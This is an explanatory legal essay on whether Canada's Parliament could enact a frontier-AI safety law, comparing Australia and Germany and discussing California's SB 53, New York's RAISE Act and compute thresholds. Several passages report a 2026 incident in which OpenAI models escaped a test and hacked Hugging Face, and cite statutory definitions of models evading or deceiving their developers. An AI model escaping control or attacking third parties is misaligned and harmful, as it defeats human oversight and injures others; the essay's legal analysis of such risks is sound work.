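# How federal constitutions shape national AI safety law: Canada, with Australia and Germany compared

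## Division of powers, and a sample law on frontier AI

A federation is a country whose constitution divides the power to make laws between a national parliament and the legislatures of its regions (provinces in Canada, states in Australia and Germany). The national parliament cannot take back the regions' powers, as it can in a unitary country such as France, where regional governments hold only the powers that parliament lends them. As a result, according to *Comparative Constitutional Law (U.S./Canada/Australia)* (2009), a casebook for law students, a federal constitution keeps the national government from exercising some powers even when its officials think the country would do better if they had them.

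A national parliament can make law to control dangerous AI systems only if the constitution gives it power over the subject. Otherwise the statute is void, however good its policy, and a company fined under it need not pay.

Federal constitutions divide power by subject. In Canada, a subject on which the constitution lets one level of government make laws, such as banking, patents or criminal law, is called a head of power. Canada's lists date from 1867, Australia's from 1901 and Germany's from 1949, and none of them mentions artificial intelligence. A parliament that wants to legislate on AI must therefore bring its law under a head written for other purposes. AI fits these heads poorly because the same technology is used in banks, hospitals, schools and police stations, which federations assign to different governments. Whittington, Thomas and Clinch (2026), in *Governing AI in Federal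 Systems*, drew much the same conclusion from a workshop of 17 experts from nine countries.

Each constitution has a rule for subjects it does not list. In Canada, they fall to the national Parliament, which may make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of the country on any matter that the constitution does not give exclusively to the provinces. Australia's constitution lists the national parliament's powers and, with few exceptions, leaves the rest to the states. In Germany, the states likewise hold every law-making power that the constitution, the Basic Law, does not give to the federation.

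In practice, Canada's provincial list leaves little outside it, although on those rules alone Canada would seem the easiest of the three countries for a national AI law. The list includes "property and civil rights in the province", which courts read to cover contracts, property, compensation for injuries and most of the rules that businesses must follow. The casebook traces the phrase to the Quebec Act of 1774, which restored French civil law in the colony Britain had conquered. French Canadians kept that protection when the provinces united in 1867. They had little attachment to the old French criminal law, which admitted confessions obtained by torture, so criminal law went to the national Parliament. A statute that tells AI companies how to run their business is therefore provincial by default, and the federal government has to identify a head of power that covers it.

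### How a Canadian court tests a law

If a company challenges a fine by arguing that Parliament had no power to pass the statute, the judge first decides what the law is really about, which Canadian courts call its pith and substance. This depends on the law's purpose and effects. The judge determines the purpose from the text, the preamble, the debates in the legislature and the history of the problem. The effects include changes to people's rights and duties as well as what happens in practice.

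Canadian courts give little weight to a statute's name when deciding which level of government had the power to pass it. In 1989 Nova Scotia passed a law that confined certain medical procedures, including abortion, to hospitals, and defended it as a measure against private medicine. The Supreme Court of Canada found from the record that the government had acted to stop Dr. Henry Morgentaler from running an abortion clinic in Halifax. In 1993 it held that the law was in substance a criminal prohibition and struck it down, because only Parliament can pass criminal law.

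How the court words the matter of a law can decide the case. The Supreme Court tells judges to be as precise as they can, and "regulating artificial intelligence" is too broad because it would cover many subjects on both the federal and provincial lists. The same clauses might be described as "preventing mass casualties from the most capable AI models" or as "setting rules of conduct for software companies", and each description points to a different head of power.

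After identifying the law's matter, the judge decides which head of power it belongs to. For a federal AI law, the main candidates are criminal law, trade and commerce, and the residual power over peace, order and good government. The usual rival is the provincial power over property and civil rights. In Australia, by contrast, a law can belong to several heads at once. If the matter is federal, the law is valid even if it has large side effects on provincial subjects. The judge can also test a single clause. A clause that Parliament could not have passed as a separate law may still be upheld as part of a valid statute, but the more it intrudes on provincial power, the more closely it has to serve the rest of the scheme.

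Last, the judge checks whether valid federal and provincial laws overlap. Under the double aspect rule, both levels of government may regulate the same activity, each for a purpose within its own powers. For example, a drunk driver can face both federal and provincial law for the same incident. Parliament makes drunk driving a crime to punish dangerous conduct, and the provinces, to keep the roads safe, suspend the licences of drivers who fail a roadside breath test.

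If the two laws conflict, the federal one prevails under the doctrine of paramountcy. Alberta, for example, suspended an uninsured driver's licence to make him repay what the province had paid the victim of his accident. He went bankrupt, and federal bankruptcy law released him from the debt. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Alberta could not keep using the suspension to collect a debt he no longer owed. The provincial law remained in force and still applied wherever it did not conflict with the federal one.

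A provincial rule can be stricter than federal law without conflicting with it. Federal tobacco law allowed shops to display cigarettes, and Saskatchewan forbade displays wherever people under 18 could enter. The Supreme Court let both laws stand in 2005, because a shopkeeper could obey both by putting the cigarettes out of sight. The court finds a conflict only where nobody can comply with both laws, or where the provincial law defeats the purpose of the federal one.

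The division of powers determines which legislature may pass a law. Rights limit what any legislature may do to people, either absolutely or unless it has a good enough reason. In Canada these limits come mainly from the Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982. Morgentaler's cases illustrate the difference. In 1988, five years before the Nova Scotia ruling, the Supreme Court decided his challenge to the federal ban on abortions outside an approved hospital procedure. It agreed that Parliament had the power to pass the ban as criminal law, but struck it down because it violated women's security of the person. The court struck down Nova Scotia's law because the province lacked the power to pass it, so it did not need to consider the Charter.

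The remedies also differ. If a law exceeds the powers of one level of government, the other level can usually pass it. Passing it at the other level does not fix a rights problem, but a legislature can defend a limit on rights as reasonable, or use the Charter's notwithstanding clause to override some rights for five years at a time. No clause lets Parliament override the division of powers. Germany's Basic Law also has a full list of enforceable rights. Australia has no national bill of rights and its constitution protects only a few rights, so an AI law there would face fewer rights challenges.

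### The sample law

Courts rule on clauses, and a parliament's powers are easiest to test against a definite text. Take a national statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Call it the sample law. It imposes five duties:

1. A company that develops a frontier model must register with a national regulator.
2. It must publish a safety plan, and test each model before releasing it.
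3. It must report serious incidents to the regulator.
4. It must obey if the regulator orders it to halt a training run or to withdraw a model.
5. It must pay fines if it breaks these rules, and the worst breaches carry criminal penalties.

Much of this is already law in the United States. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, counts three states with frontier AI statutes: California, New York and Illinois. All three statutes focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

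California moved first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan includes how the company judges whether a model is dangerous, how it responds if one is, how it guards the model from theft, and how it handles the risks of using the model internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

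The statute defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

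SB 53 requires each company to follow the plan it wrote, but does not prescribe any particular test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends this design, arguing that companies have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies get the means to check what companies tell them. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Illinois has since enacted a statute, signed in July 2026, that requires audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

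The nearest match for registration is in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its main owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it every two years. Developers also share the cost of the office that supervises them. They have 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and civil penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

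The power to halt training or withdraw a model has less precedent than any other part of the sample law. The European Union's AI Act provides for withdrawing a general-purpose model from the market. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a government bill of 2022 that never passed, contained a milder version. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, describes a power for the minister to order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system in certain circumstances, along with monetary penalties and criminal offences. Neither measure covers stopping a model while a company is still training it. That idea is still only a proposal, though it has reached the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself among the principles for legislation proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.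 The halt power also intrudes furthest into how a company runs its business, so a court would examine it most closely.

The American statutes show that a legislature can write workable rules on registration, safety plans and incident reports, and that companies can operate under them. They are weaker evidence that Canada's Parliament has the power to enact such rules, because an American state has a general power to legislate, while Parliament needs a head of power. The penalties in California and New York are also civil. In Canada, the criminal part of the fifth duty matters for the law's validity as well as for deterrence, because Parliament's criminal law power covers only laws that prohibit something and attach a penalty.

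### The trouble with defining "frontier"

Every duty in the sample law depends on the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 defines it as a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). New York uses the same threshold. Most of the heavier duties in both states apply only to a "large" developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million.

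A rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. The operations needed for a model's main training run come to about six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) that it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.9 × 10^25 operations,

which falls just short of the line.

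Legislators like computation as a measure because a company can work it out in advance. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and look for ones that developers can apply before they start training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on the first two criteria. A test of what the model can do comes after much of the training is done, which is late for registration and even later for an order to halt.

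The threshold's weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger, and it has become a less reliable one. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, so the threshold then seemed to identify only the most advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a statute with that threshold would not cover them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these include models that set new performance records.

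A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that "most" is consistent with the very largest Claude models being above the threshold. The threshold may therefore still cover a company's flagship model but not models that are nearly as capable.

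Better training methods are the main cause. When researchers make training three times as efficient, a company can reach the same level of ability with a third of the operations, so a fixed threshold in a statute covers less with each improvement. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's example of three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities.

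Outsiders have also been unable to check the training-compute figures, which AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outside observers had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left a real incident outside regulation.

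He meant the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the statute, which it had earlier opposed. The threshold may not be the only gap. Even if a model is above it, a hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A drafter of the sample law would have to fix the definition of an incident as well as the definition of a model.

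One fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 operations since June 2026, and the EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. A lower threshold would work for a while, but the same drift will make it outdated too, and in the meantime it covers more models that are not dangerous. Another fix is to regulate by ability. Kaplan proposes that companies pace their work by what finished models can do, how well the models can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI the models do themselves, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. These measures are closer to the danger but harder to write into a penal statute, because a company has to know beforehand whether the rule applies to it. A drafter could require companies to register according to their size or spending, and attach the heavier duties to models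 that show dangerous abilities in tests.

Someone also has to keep the definition current. California's bill at first let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations, which have no legal force until the legislature acts. Canada's failed bill, by contrast, left even the meaning of "high-impact" to cabinet regulations, and Scassa criticised how much of the bill's substance lay outside its text.

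In a federation, the definition also affects whether the law is constitutionally valid. If it covers only a few models capable of mass harm, the federal government can argue that the law's pith and substance is public safety. If it is broad enough to cover ordinary commercial software, the same five duties look much more like business regulation, which in Canada is mostly a provincial power.

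## Canada's criminal law power

A lawyer defending the sample law as a public safety measure would start with section 91(27) of the Constitution Act, 1867, which gives Parliament alone the power to make criminal law. The power reaches well beyond the Criminal Code. Parliament has relied on it to restrict tobacco advertising, control toxic chemicals and make gun owners register their guns, and each time the Supreme Court agreed that the statute was criminal law.

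### The three requirements

A valid criminal law must prohibit something, attach a penalty and have a criminal law purpose. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis restated this test in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020). (A reference is a question that a government puts to a court about whether a law is valid, without waiting for someone to break it.) The purpose requirement exists because the other two are easy to meet. Without it, Parliament could take over any provincial subject by banning something and fining the people who did it.

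The requirement dates from a 1949 case about margarine. Parliament had banned its manufacture and sale, and the Supreme Court held that this was not criminal law, because the ban protected dairy farmers from competition. Justice Ivan Rand wrote that a criminal prohibition should aim at an "evil or injurious or undesirable effect upon the public", and named peace, order, security, health and morality as its usual ends. Courts have since added other purposes, but not the promotion of an industry. A preamble about making Canada competitive in AI would therefore weaken the argument that the sample law falls under this power.

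Health and safety statutes can meet the test if Parliament writes them as bans with exceptions. For example, nobody may sell a drug unless it meets the standards in the regulations. The manufacturer has to deal with inspectors, forms and technical rules, but a court still finds a prohibition, a penalty and a danger to health. A Canadian appeal court upheld a ban on adulterated food on this basis as early as 1933.

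### Tobacco and toxic chemicals

In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a federal statute that banned tobacco advertising and the sale of tobacco in packages without prescribed health warnings. A Quebec trial judge thought the statute regulated one industry's advertising, which would make it a provincial matter. The Quebec Court of Appeal thought it protected public health, and the Supreme Court agreed 7–2. The companies pointed out that smoking was still legal. Justice Gérard La Forest answered that once Parliament has a criminal law purpose, it can pursue that purpose indirectly, in this case by banning promotion that encouraged people to smoke. Justices Sopinka and Major dissented because they did not think advertising a lawful product was harmful enough to be a crime.

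The companies still won because the court found, by five votes to four, that the advertising ban and the compulsory warnings limited freedom of expression more than the government had justified. An AI company could likewise concede that the criminal law power covers a duty to publish a safety plan but still challenge that duty under the Charter.

*Hydro-Québec* followed two years later. Prosecutors accused the utility of dumping PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, into a river in early 1990. They relied on an interim order under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997). The environment minister had set the one-gram daily limit on releases in that order, and the limit did not appear in the statute. Hydro-Québec argued that Parliament had no power to authorise such an order. Every lower court agreed, according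 to the Canadian Environmental Law Association's article *Hydro-Quebec decision loud hurray or last hurrah*.

The Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four. La Forest, again writing for the majority, held that protecting the environment is a criminal law purpose in its own right. The form of the statute was a harder issue because the contested part of the Act did not itself ban any chemical. It defined toxicity in general terms, had officials assess substances, and let cabinet decide which ones to list and what to forbid. La Forest accepted this arrangement because Parliament could not foresee every dangerous substance, and because the procedure narrowed a vast number of substances to the few that needed control.

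The dissenters agreed that environmental protection was a proper purpose, but thought the statute was regulation rather than criminal law. The provisions forbade nothing until the executive acted, and cabinet could exempt a province that had equivalent rules. The dissenters found it strange to call something a crime when its definition was left entirely to ministers.

Deimann's comment in the McGill Law Journal, *R. v. Hydro-Quebec*, argued that the majority's decision significantly widened the form that criminal law may take. Attaran, in *Hazardous Waste?*, called it the high-water mark of the criminal law power. The decision is a helpful precedent for the sample law, although the majority prevailed by a single vote. Legislators who write rules for AI face the same difficulty, because they do not know which future models will turn out to be dangerous.

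### Licences for guns and fertility clinics

Licensing is a harder case for the criminal law power than a ban, and the Supreme Court's rulings on it point in different directions. In 2000 the court unanimously upheld the Firearms Act, which required gun owners to hold licences and register every gun, including ordinary hunting rifles. Alberta objected that registering guns was no different from registering cars, which the provinces do. The court replied that Parliament was controlling guns because they are dangerous, while the provinces regulate cars mainly as a means of transport. It also found that the Act's offences served public safety in their own right and were not there merely to make people comply with an administrative scheme. (Parliament abolished the register for most rifles and shotguns in 2012, which was a political choice.)

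Ten years later, Quebec successfully challenged much of the federal Assisted Human Reproduction Act. It contested the rules for ordinary fertility treatment and embryo research, which the Act allowed only under federal regulations and with a federal licence. Quebec did not contest the Act's outright bans on practices such as human cloning and paying surrogate mothers.

The court split four, four and one. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and three colleagues would have upheld everything because they thought Parliament had banned harmful practices and used regulations to make exceptions. Justices LeBel and Deschamps, with two others, thought the contested provisions regulated a beneficial medical service, which is a provincial matter. Justice Thomas Cromwell's vote therefore decided the outcome. He upheld a few provisions, including bans on using a person's sperm or eggs to create an embryo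 without consent and, in most cases, on taking them from minors. He rejected the licensing of clinics, the broad controls on treatment and research, and the rules on collecting health information, all of which depended on continuing supervision.

The judges in that case also disagreed about how closely a court should examine the harm. As Karakatsanis later recounted, eight of the nine accepted that Parliament needs a "reasoned apprehension of harm". McLachlin did not want judges to question Parliament's wisdom. LeBel and Deschamps wanted them to check whether Parliament had identified conduct or facts that supported its fear. Cromwell adopted neither approach, so the question was still open when the Court heard the genetic testing case.

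### The 2020 split over harm

The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract or service, or to use someone's results in those settings without written consent. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Quebec asked its Court of Appeal whether the Act was criminal law, and five judges unanimously held that most of it was not, according to Wagners' *Legal Update*, a law firm's note. The federal government also argued against the Act, which members of Parliament had passed over cabinet's objections. A patients' coalition had to appeal to the Supreme Court, where it won five to four.

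The five disagreed on their reasons. Justice Karakatsanis, with Justices Abella and Martin, held that the Act protected autonomy, privacy, equality and public health. In her view, Parliament need not prove that a harm reaches any particular degree of seriousness, and may act early against risks "of an unknown nature or degree". She noted that the number of recognised genetic tests had grown from 100 in the early 2000s to well over 30,000 in 2016. Nobody could tell what later tests would reveal or how companies might abuse the results.

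Justice Michael Moldaver, with Justice Côté, upheld the Act on narrower ground. He saw it as a health measure and relied on evidence before Parliament that people were refusing tests that could have helped them. A doctor had told a parliamentary committee about twin sisters who developed breast cancer at 43 and 44. Both refused to be tested because they feared becoming uninsurable and worried about the consequences for their children.

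Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Act regulated contracts, especially for insurance and employment, to promote health. The dissenters said a threat must be "real", meaning that Parliament has a concrete basis for fearing it. In their view, Parliament had neither clearly defined the threat nor supplied evidence for it.

No majority of the court agreed on how little evidence is enough. Lawyers often quote Karakatsanis as speaking for the majority, but only three judges signed her opinion, and Moldaver did not need to decide the point because he found the evidence ample. The vote count is also a poor guide to the next case, because Abella, Moldaver and Brown have since left the court.

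*Erring in Law and in Fact*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, criticizes the decision, arguing that the public had long worried about genetic discrimination on limited evidence and that the majority misapplied the harm standard. The criticism has some force against Karakatsanis's opinion but less against Moldaver's, because the harm he relied on was patients' refusal of tests, which could injure them even if their fear of discrimination was exaggerated.

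### Plastics, and how much Parliament can leave to officials

The courts are now considering the same environmental statute again, this time over plastic. In 2021 cabinet listed "plastic manufactured items" as toxic, and in 2022 it began to phase in a ban on six single-use products, including straws, cutlery and takeout containers. An industry coalition and three chemical companies challenged the listing, with support from Alberta and Saskatchewan. In 2023 the Federal Court agreed with the challengers. It found the listing too broad, because the government had not shown that all plastic items cause harm, and held that the listing went beyond the criminal law power.

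On January 30, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling in *Attorney General of Canada v. Responsible Plastic Use Coalition*. Justice Donald Rennie explained that the statute works in two steps. Cabinet first lists a substance, which does not itself prohibit or punish anything. It may then make regulations that ban or limit particular products, and it uses the criminal law power only at this second step. The companies had challenged only the listing, so Rennie saw no constitutional problem to resolve.

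The companies also argued that only 1% of plastic enters the environment each year. Rennie answered that this 1% amounts to 29,000 tonnes, which cabinet was trying to deal with. He asked whether 10% or 25% would be enough if 1% was too little. He did not think judges should choose the figure.

Rennie also commented on harm, though his remarks do not bind later courts. He read Kasirer's "concrete basis" as a warning that a harm cannot be "illusory, speculative or a pretext". In his view, the harm needs some grounding in evidence, logic or common sense, and beyond that judges should leave the choice to Parliament. This reading understates the gap between the 2020 opinions. The dissenters required more than Rennie suggests, since Kasirer found no adequate evidence in a record that Moldaver considered ample.

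The ruling is not final. The coalition applied for permission to appeal on March 31, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Responsible Plastic Use Coalition, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada* (2026). The court granted it on October 15, according to The Canadian Press' *Supreme Court will hear appeal affecting Ottawa's single-use plastics ban* (2026). As of November 14, the court had set no hearing date and the ban remained in force, according to St.Pierre's *The cost of plastic* (2026).

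For now, Parliament can leave much of the content of a criminal statute to cabinet regulations. The Court of Appeal held that a law is not invalid just because officials might misuse the discretion it gives them. Judges assume that officials will stay within the constitution, and can strike down a regulation that violates it.

The discretion still has limits. In 2023 the Supreme Court found much of the federal Impact Assessment Act unconstitutional. The Act required officials to weigh matters outside federal jurisdiction and make decisions with immediate effects on provincial subjects. The environmental statute is safer from constitutional challenge because it ties every regulation to a substance that meets a legal definition of toxicity. A statute that let officials decide what danger they were regulating would be much more vulnerable. University of Toronto researchers raised this doubt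 about the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in an interview with Canadian Lawyer.

### The sample law, duty by duty

A requirement to test models before release fits the criminal law power best. Parliament could make it an offence to release a frontier model without testing it for specified dangers, much as the tobacco statute banned selling packages without warnings. Cabinet could set the tests by regulation. The environmental statute already lets cabinet prescribe test procedures for toxic substances and require companies to hand over the results.

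A duty to follow a safety plan is harder to fit within the criminal law power. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a company that departs from a plan it wrote itself. Some judges have objected to letting ministers define a crime, and they may object more strongly to letting the accused define it. Parliament could reduce the problem by stating in the statute which dangers a plan must address and the minimum precautions it must contain.

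Disobeying an order to withdraw a dangerous model is also easy to treat as a crime. The order itself is harder to justify as criminal law, because training or releasing the model is lawful until an official decides otherwise. In the PCB case, the nearest precedent, the minister could make an interim order when a significant danger called for immediate action, and the order lapsed after 14 days unless cabinet approved it. A halt power with a defined danger and a similar time limit would have a fair chance of being upheld, even without help from Parliament's emergency powers. A court would still be troubled that a halt order would usually single out one company, whereas the PCB order set a rule for a whole class of activity. If the regulator could stop a training run whenever it thought this was in the public interest, the power would look like general supervision of a business.

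Incident reports can support prohibitions, because a regulator needs to know what has gone wrong before it can decide what to forbid. The environmental statute lets cabinet demand information about listed substances for this reason. Whether the criminal law power supports a reporting duty depends largely on how the law defines an incident. Reports of models that escape control or help someone build a weapon serve public safety directly, whereas a duty to report every malfunction would gather general information about an industry. A reporting duty could also be struck down along with the scheme it serves, as happened to the information rules and the licensing scheme in the fertility case.

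Registration fits poorly under the criminal law power, since listing a company does not by itself prevent harm. Federal lawyers would cite the gun register and argue that the government must know who holds something so dangerous. Provincial lawyers would reply that a frontier model resembles a car or a fertility treatment, which people mostly use for good and ordinary purposes. The federal side has the better argument if the register covers a few companies whose models could cause mass casualties. The provincial side does if the regulator also approves safety plans, inspects companies all year and keeps revising how they work, because Justice Cromwell rejected that sort of supervision in 2010.

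The sample law's penalties also create a problem, because only the worst breaches are crimes and the rest lead to administrative fines. If failing to register leads only to such a fine, the government cannot easily defend the registration requirement as a criminal prohibition. It would have to argue instead that the requirement supports the offences elsewhere in the statute. A drafter relying on section 91(27) would make every breach an offence and keep the fines low for minor ones.

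### Is an AI catastrophe a "reasoned apprehension of harm"?

No AI system has yet killed people on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and experts disagree about whether one will. The federal government would have to persuade a court that Parliament may make criminal law about this danger despite that uncertainty.

The argument for a federal AI safety law could begin with the public interests it would protect. Defending the genetic testing law took a long argument connecting insurance forms with health and equality. The connection is easier to show for AI, because mass death and attacks on hospitals or power grids threaten security and health, both of which Rand listed as criminal law purposes in 1949. Only the likelihood of the harm is in dispute, and Karakatsanis wrote that Parliament may protect the public even where "the jury is still out". Rennie similarly reasoned in the plastics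 case that most criminal law is preventive, so Parliament need not wait for the injury.

The government could also cite facts, chiefly the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI models. The incident shows that a model can break out of its developer's controls and attack a third party, which sceptics could once dismiss as hypothetical. Nobody was hurt, so it does not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

A company challenging the law would answer that the Supreme Court's precedents involved harm that was already happening: smoking deaths, PCBs in rivers, shootings, and patients refusing genetic tests. The uncertainty in the 2020 case was about how far an existing problem would spread. An AI catastrophe requires several further steps: a model must gain the necessary ability, someone must misuse it or lose control of it, and the safeguards must then fail. Kasirer's approach would require a concrete basis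 for fearing that outcome, and many critics call it speculative, the word Rennie used for harms that do not count.

The company could also argue that the law covers the wrong models, because a threshold of 10^26 operations includes some before anyone has found them dangerous. The Federal Court objected to the plastics listing on similar grounds. The government overcame that objection on appeal because a listing has no consequences for anyone. Under the sample law, however, a company would have duties as soon as its model crossed the threshold.

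Parliament could answer both objections by copying the environmental statute's two steps. Cabinet would first list dangerous abilities, such as expert help with biological weapons or the ability to break into protected networks without human direction. It would then attach prohibitions to models that showed those abilities in tests. Officials could update the list without a new act. The two steps would also postpone the constitutional challenge until the regulations were made, when the government would have test results to show the court. The drawback is that the prohibitions would be delayed, as with any rule that depends on testing a model's abilities.

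The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because models have already carried them out. For weapons, Parliament would have to rely mainly on tests and expert witnesses, and the case that AI could cause human extinction rests largely on argument about systems that do not exist yet. If Parliament named the dangers separately and heard evidence on each, the prohibitions on cyberattacks and weapons would probably survive even Kasirer's approach, because he required a defined threat with a concrete basis but did not require a disaster. A statute based on extinction alone would need a majority of the court to accept the standard that three judges supported in 2020. The Supreme Court could choose a standard in the plastics appeal, unless it decides, as the Court of Appeal did, that a listing is not an exercise of the criminal law power.

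## Canada's power over trade and commerce

The sample law's register, continuing supervision of safety plans and administrative fines look like business regulation, and they fit worst under the criminal law power. Section 91(2) of the Constitution Act, 1867 seems better suited to them because it lets Parliament make laws for "the regulation of trade and commerce", which need neither a prohibition nor a criminal purpose. But since 1881 courts have read this power narrowly, because a literal reading would leave the provinces very little to regulate.

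### The two branches

The narrow reading comes from *Citizens Insurance v. Parsons*, a dispute over fire insurance. Ontario had set standard conditions for fire policies. An insurer contesting a merchant's claim argued that insurance was a trade, so only Parliament could regulate it. The case went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal.

Sir Montague Smith upheld the Ontario law. *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, by the Canadian law professors Paul Daly and Mark Mancini in Administrative Law Matters, sets out his reasoning. Read literally, "trade and commerce" would cover everything from trade agreements with foreign governments to "minute rules for regulating particular trades". But the same list separately gives Parliament power over banking, interest, bankruptcy, and weights and measures, which would have been pointless if "trade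 and commerce" already included them. A literal reading would also have taken in much of the provincial power over property and civil rights, since most trade consists of contracts and most contracts are local.

Smith therefore divided the federal power into two branches. The first covers trade that crosses a provincial or national border. The second, which he proposed tentatively with the words "it may be", covers "general regulation of trade affecting the whole dominion". Neither branch lets Parliament regulate the contracts of a particular business within a province.

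Later cases show how closely a law under the first branch must be tied to trade across a border. In 1916 the Privy Council struck down a federal statute that required insurance companies to hold a federal licence, because Parliament could not license a particular trade that people were otherwise free to carry on in their province. In 1971, however, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling imported oil west of Ottawa, even for sales within one province, because the ban was an integral part of a policy on imports. But in 1980 it ruled five to four that Parliament could not impose its grading standards on local sales of apples. A shop had offered the apples under a valid provincial law with similar grades.

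A Californian company that sells access to its model in Canada is clearly trading across a border, and so is a Toronto company with customers in Calgary. Parliament could make safety testing a condition of offering a model across a border. The oil case suggests that it could also control some local sales if the border rule would not work otherwise. Duties that begin before a company has anything to sell are harder to justify, because nothing crosses a border when a training run starts in Toronto. A compulsory register of all frontier model developers also seems hard to justify, because it resembles the insurance licence struck down in 1916.

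The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act relied on this branch. University of Toronto researchers told Canadian Lawyer that relying on it would have limited what later regulations could do, because each would have needed a rational and functional connection to cross-border trade. They thought the general branch would give Parliament more room.

### The General Motors indicators

The general branch remained uncertain for almost a century after *Parsons*. In 1977 the Supreme Court refused to use it to uphold a federal rule against dishonest business practices. According to a textbook chapter, *C. General Regulation of Trade Affecting the Whole Dominion*, Chief Justice Bora Laskin objected that the rule depended on private lawsuits, with no agency to oversee it. He suggested that a scheme run by a federal regulator might have survived.

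The modern test comes from a dispute over car loans. City National Leasing complained that General Motors was subsidising low-interest loans for its competitors, according to Quimbee's *General Motors of Canada Ltd. v. City National Leasing*, a case summary. It sued under the federal competition statute, which let the victims of price discrimination claim damages. General Motors replied that lawsuits between private companies were a provincial matter. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the statute, and Chief Justice Brian Dickson listed five indicators of a valid law under the general branch:

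1. The law is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. A regulatory agency oversees the scheme.
3. The law is concerned with trade as a whole rather than with a particular industry.
4. The constitution would not enable the provinces, alone or together, to enact the scheme.
5. Leaving out one or more provinces would jeopardise the scheme in the rest of the country.

The list is not exhaustive, and a law can be valid without meeting every item. Competition law meets all five. If one province tolerated price-fixing, the companies there could distort the market everywhere else. The provinces can still deal with competition under their own powers, for example through consumer protection.

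The sample law easily satisfies the first two indicators because it sets up a single scheme under a national regulator, but that does not prove much. In *Parliament's General Trade and Commerce Power*, a briefing for Canadian legislators, Lord (2019) notes that the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg thought the Supreme Court had never justified using these indicators to decide who may legislate. Other scholars find them too easy to satisfy. Hoi Kong defends them, arguing that the cost of running an agency discourages Parliament from intervening unless it has to.

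The third indicator is the hardest for the sample law to meet, because frontier AI is an industry. The federal side's better argument is that the law protects the economy from a danger that happens to come from one industry. Federal lawyers could also point out that banks, hospitals and factories all use the industry's products, and that the Supreme Court upheld the federal trademark statute in 2005 partly because trademarks apply across industries. But many industries use trucks, and that does not make every rule for truckers a law about trade as a whole.

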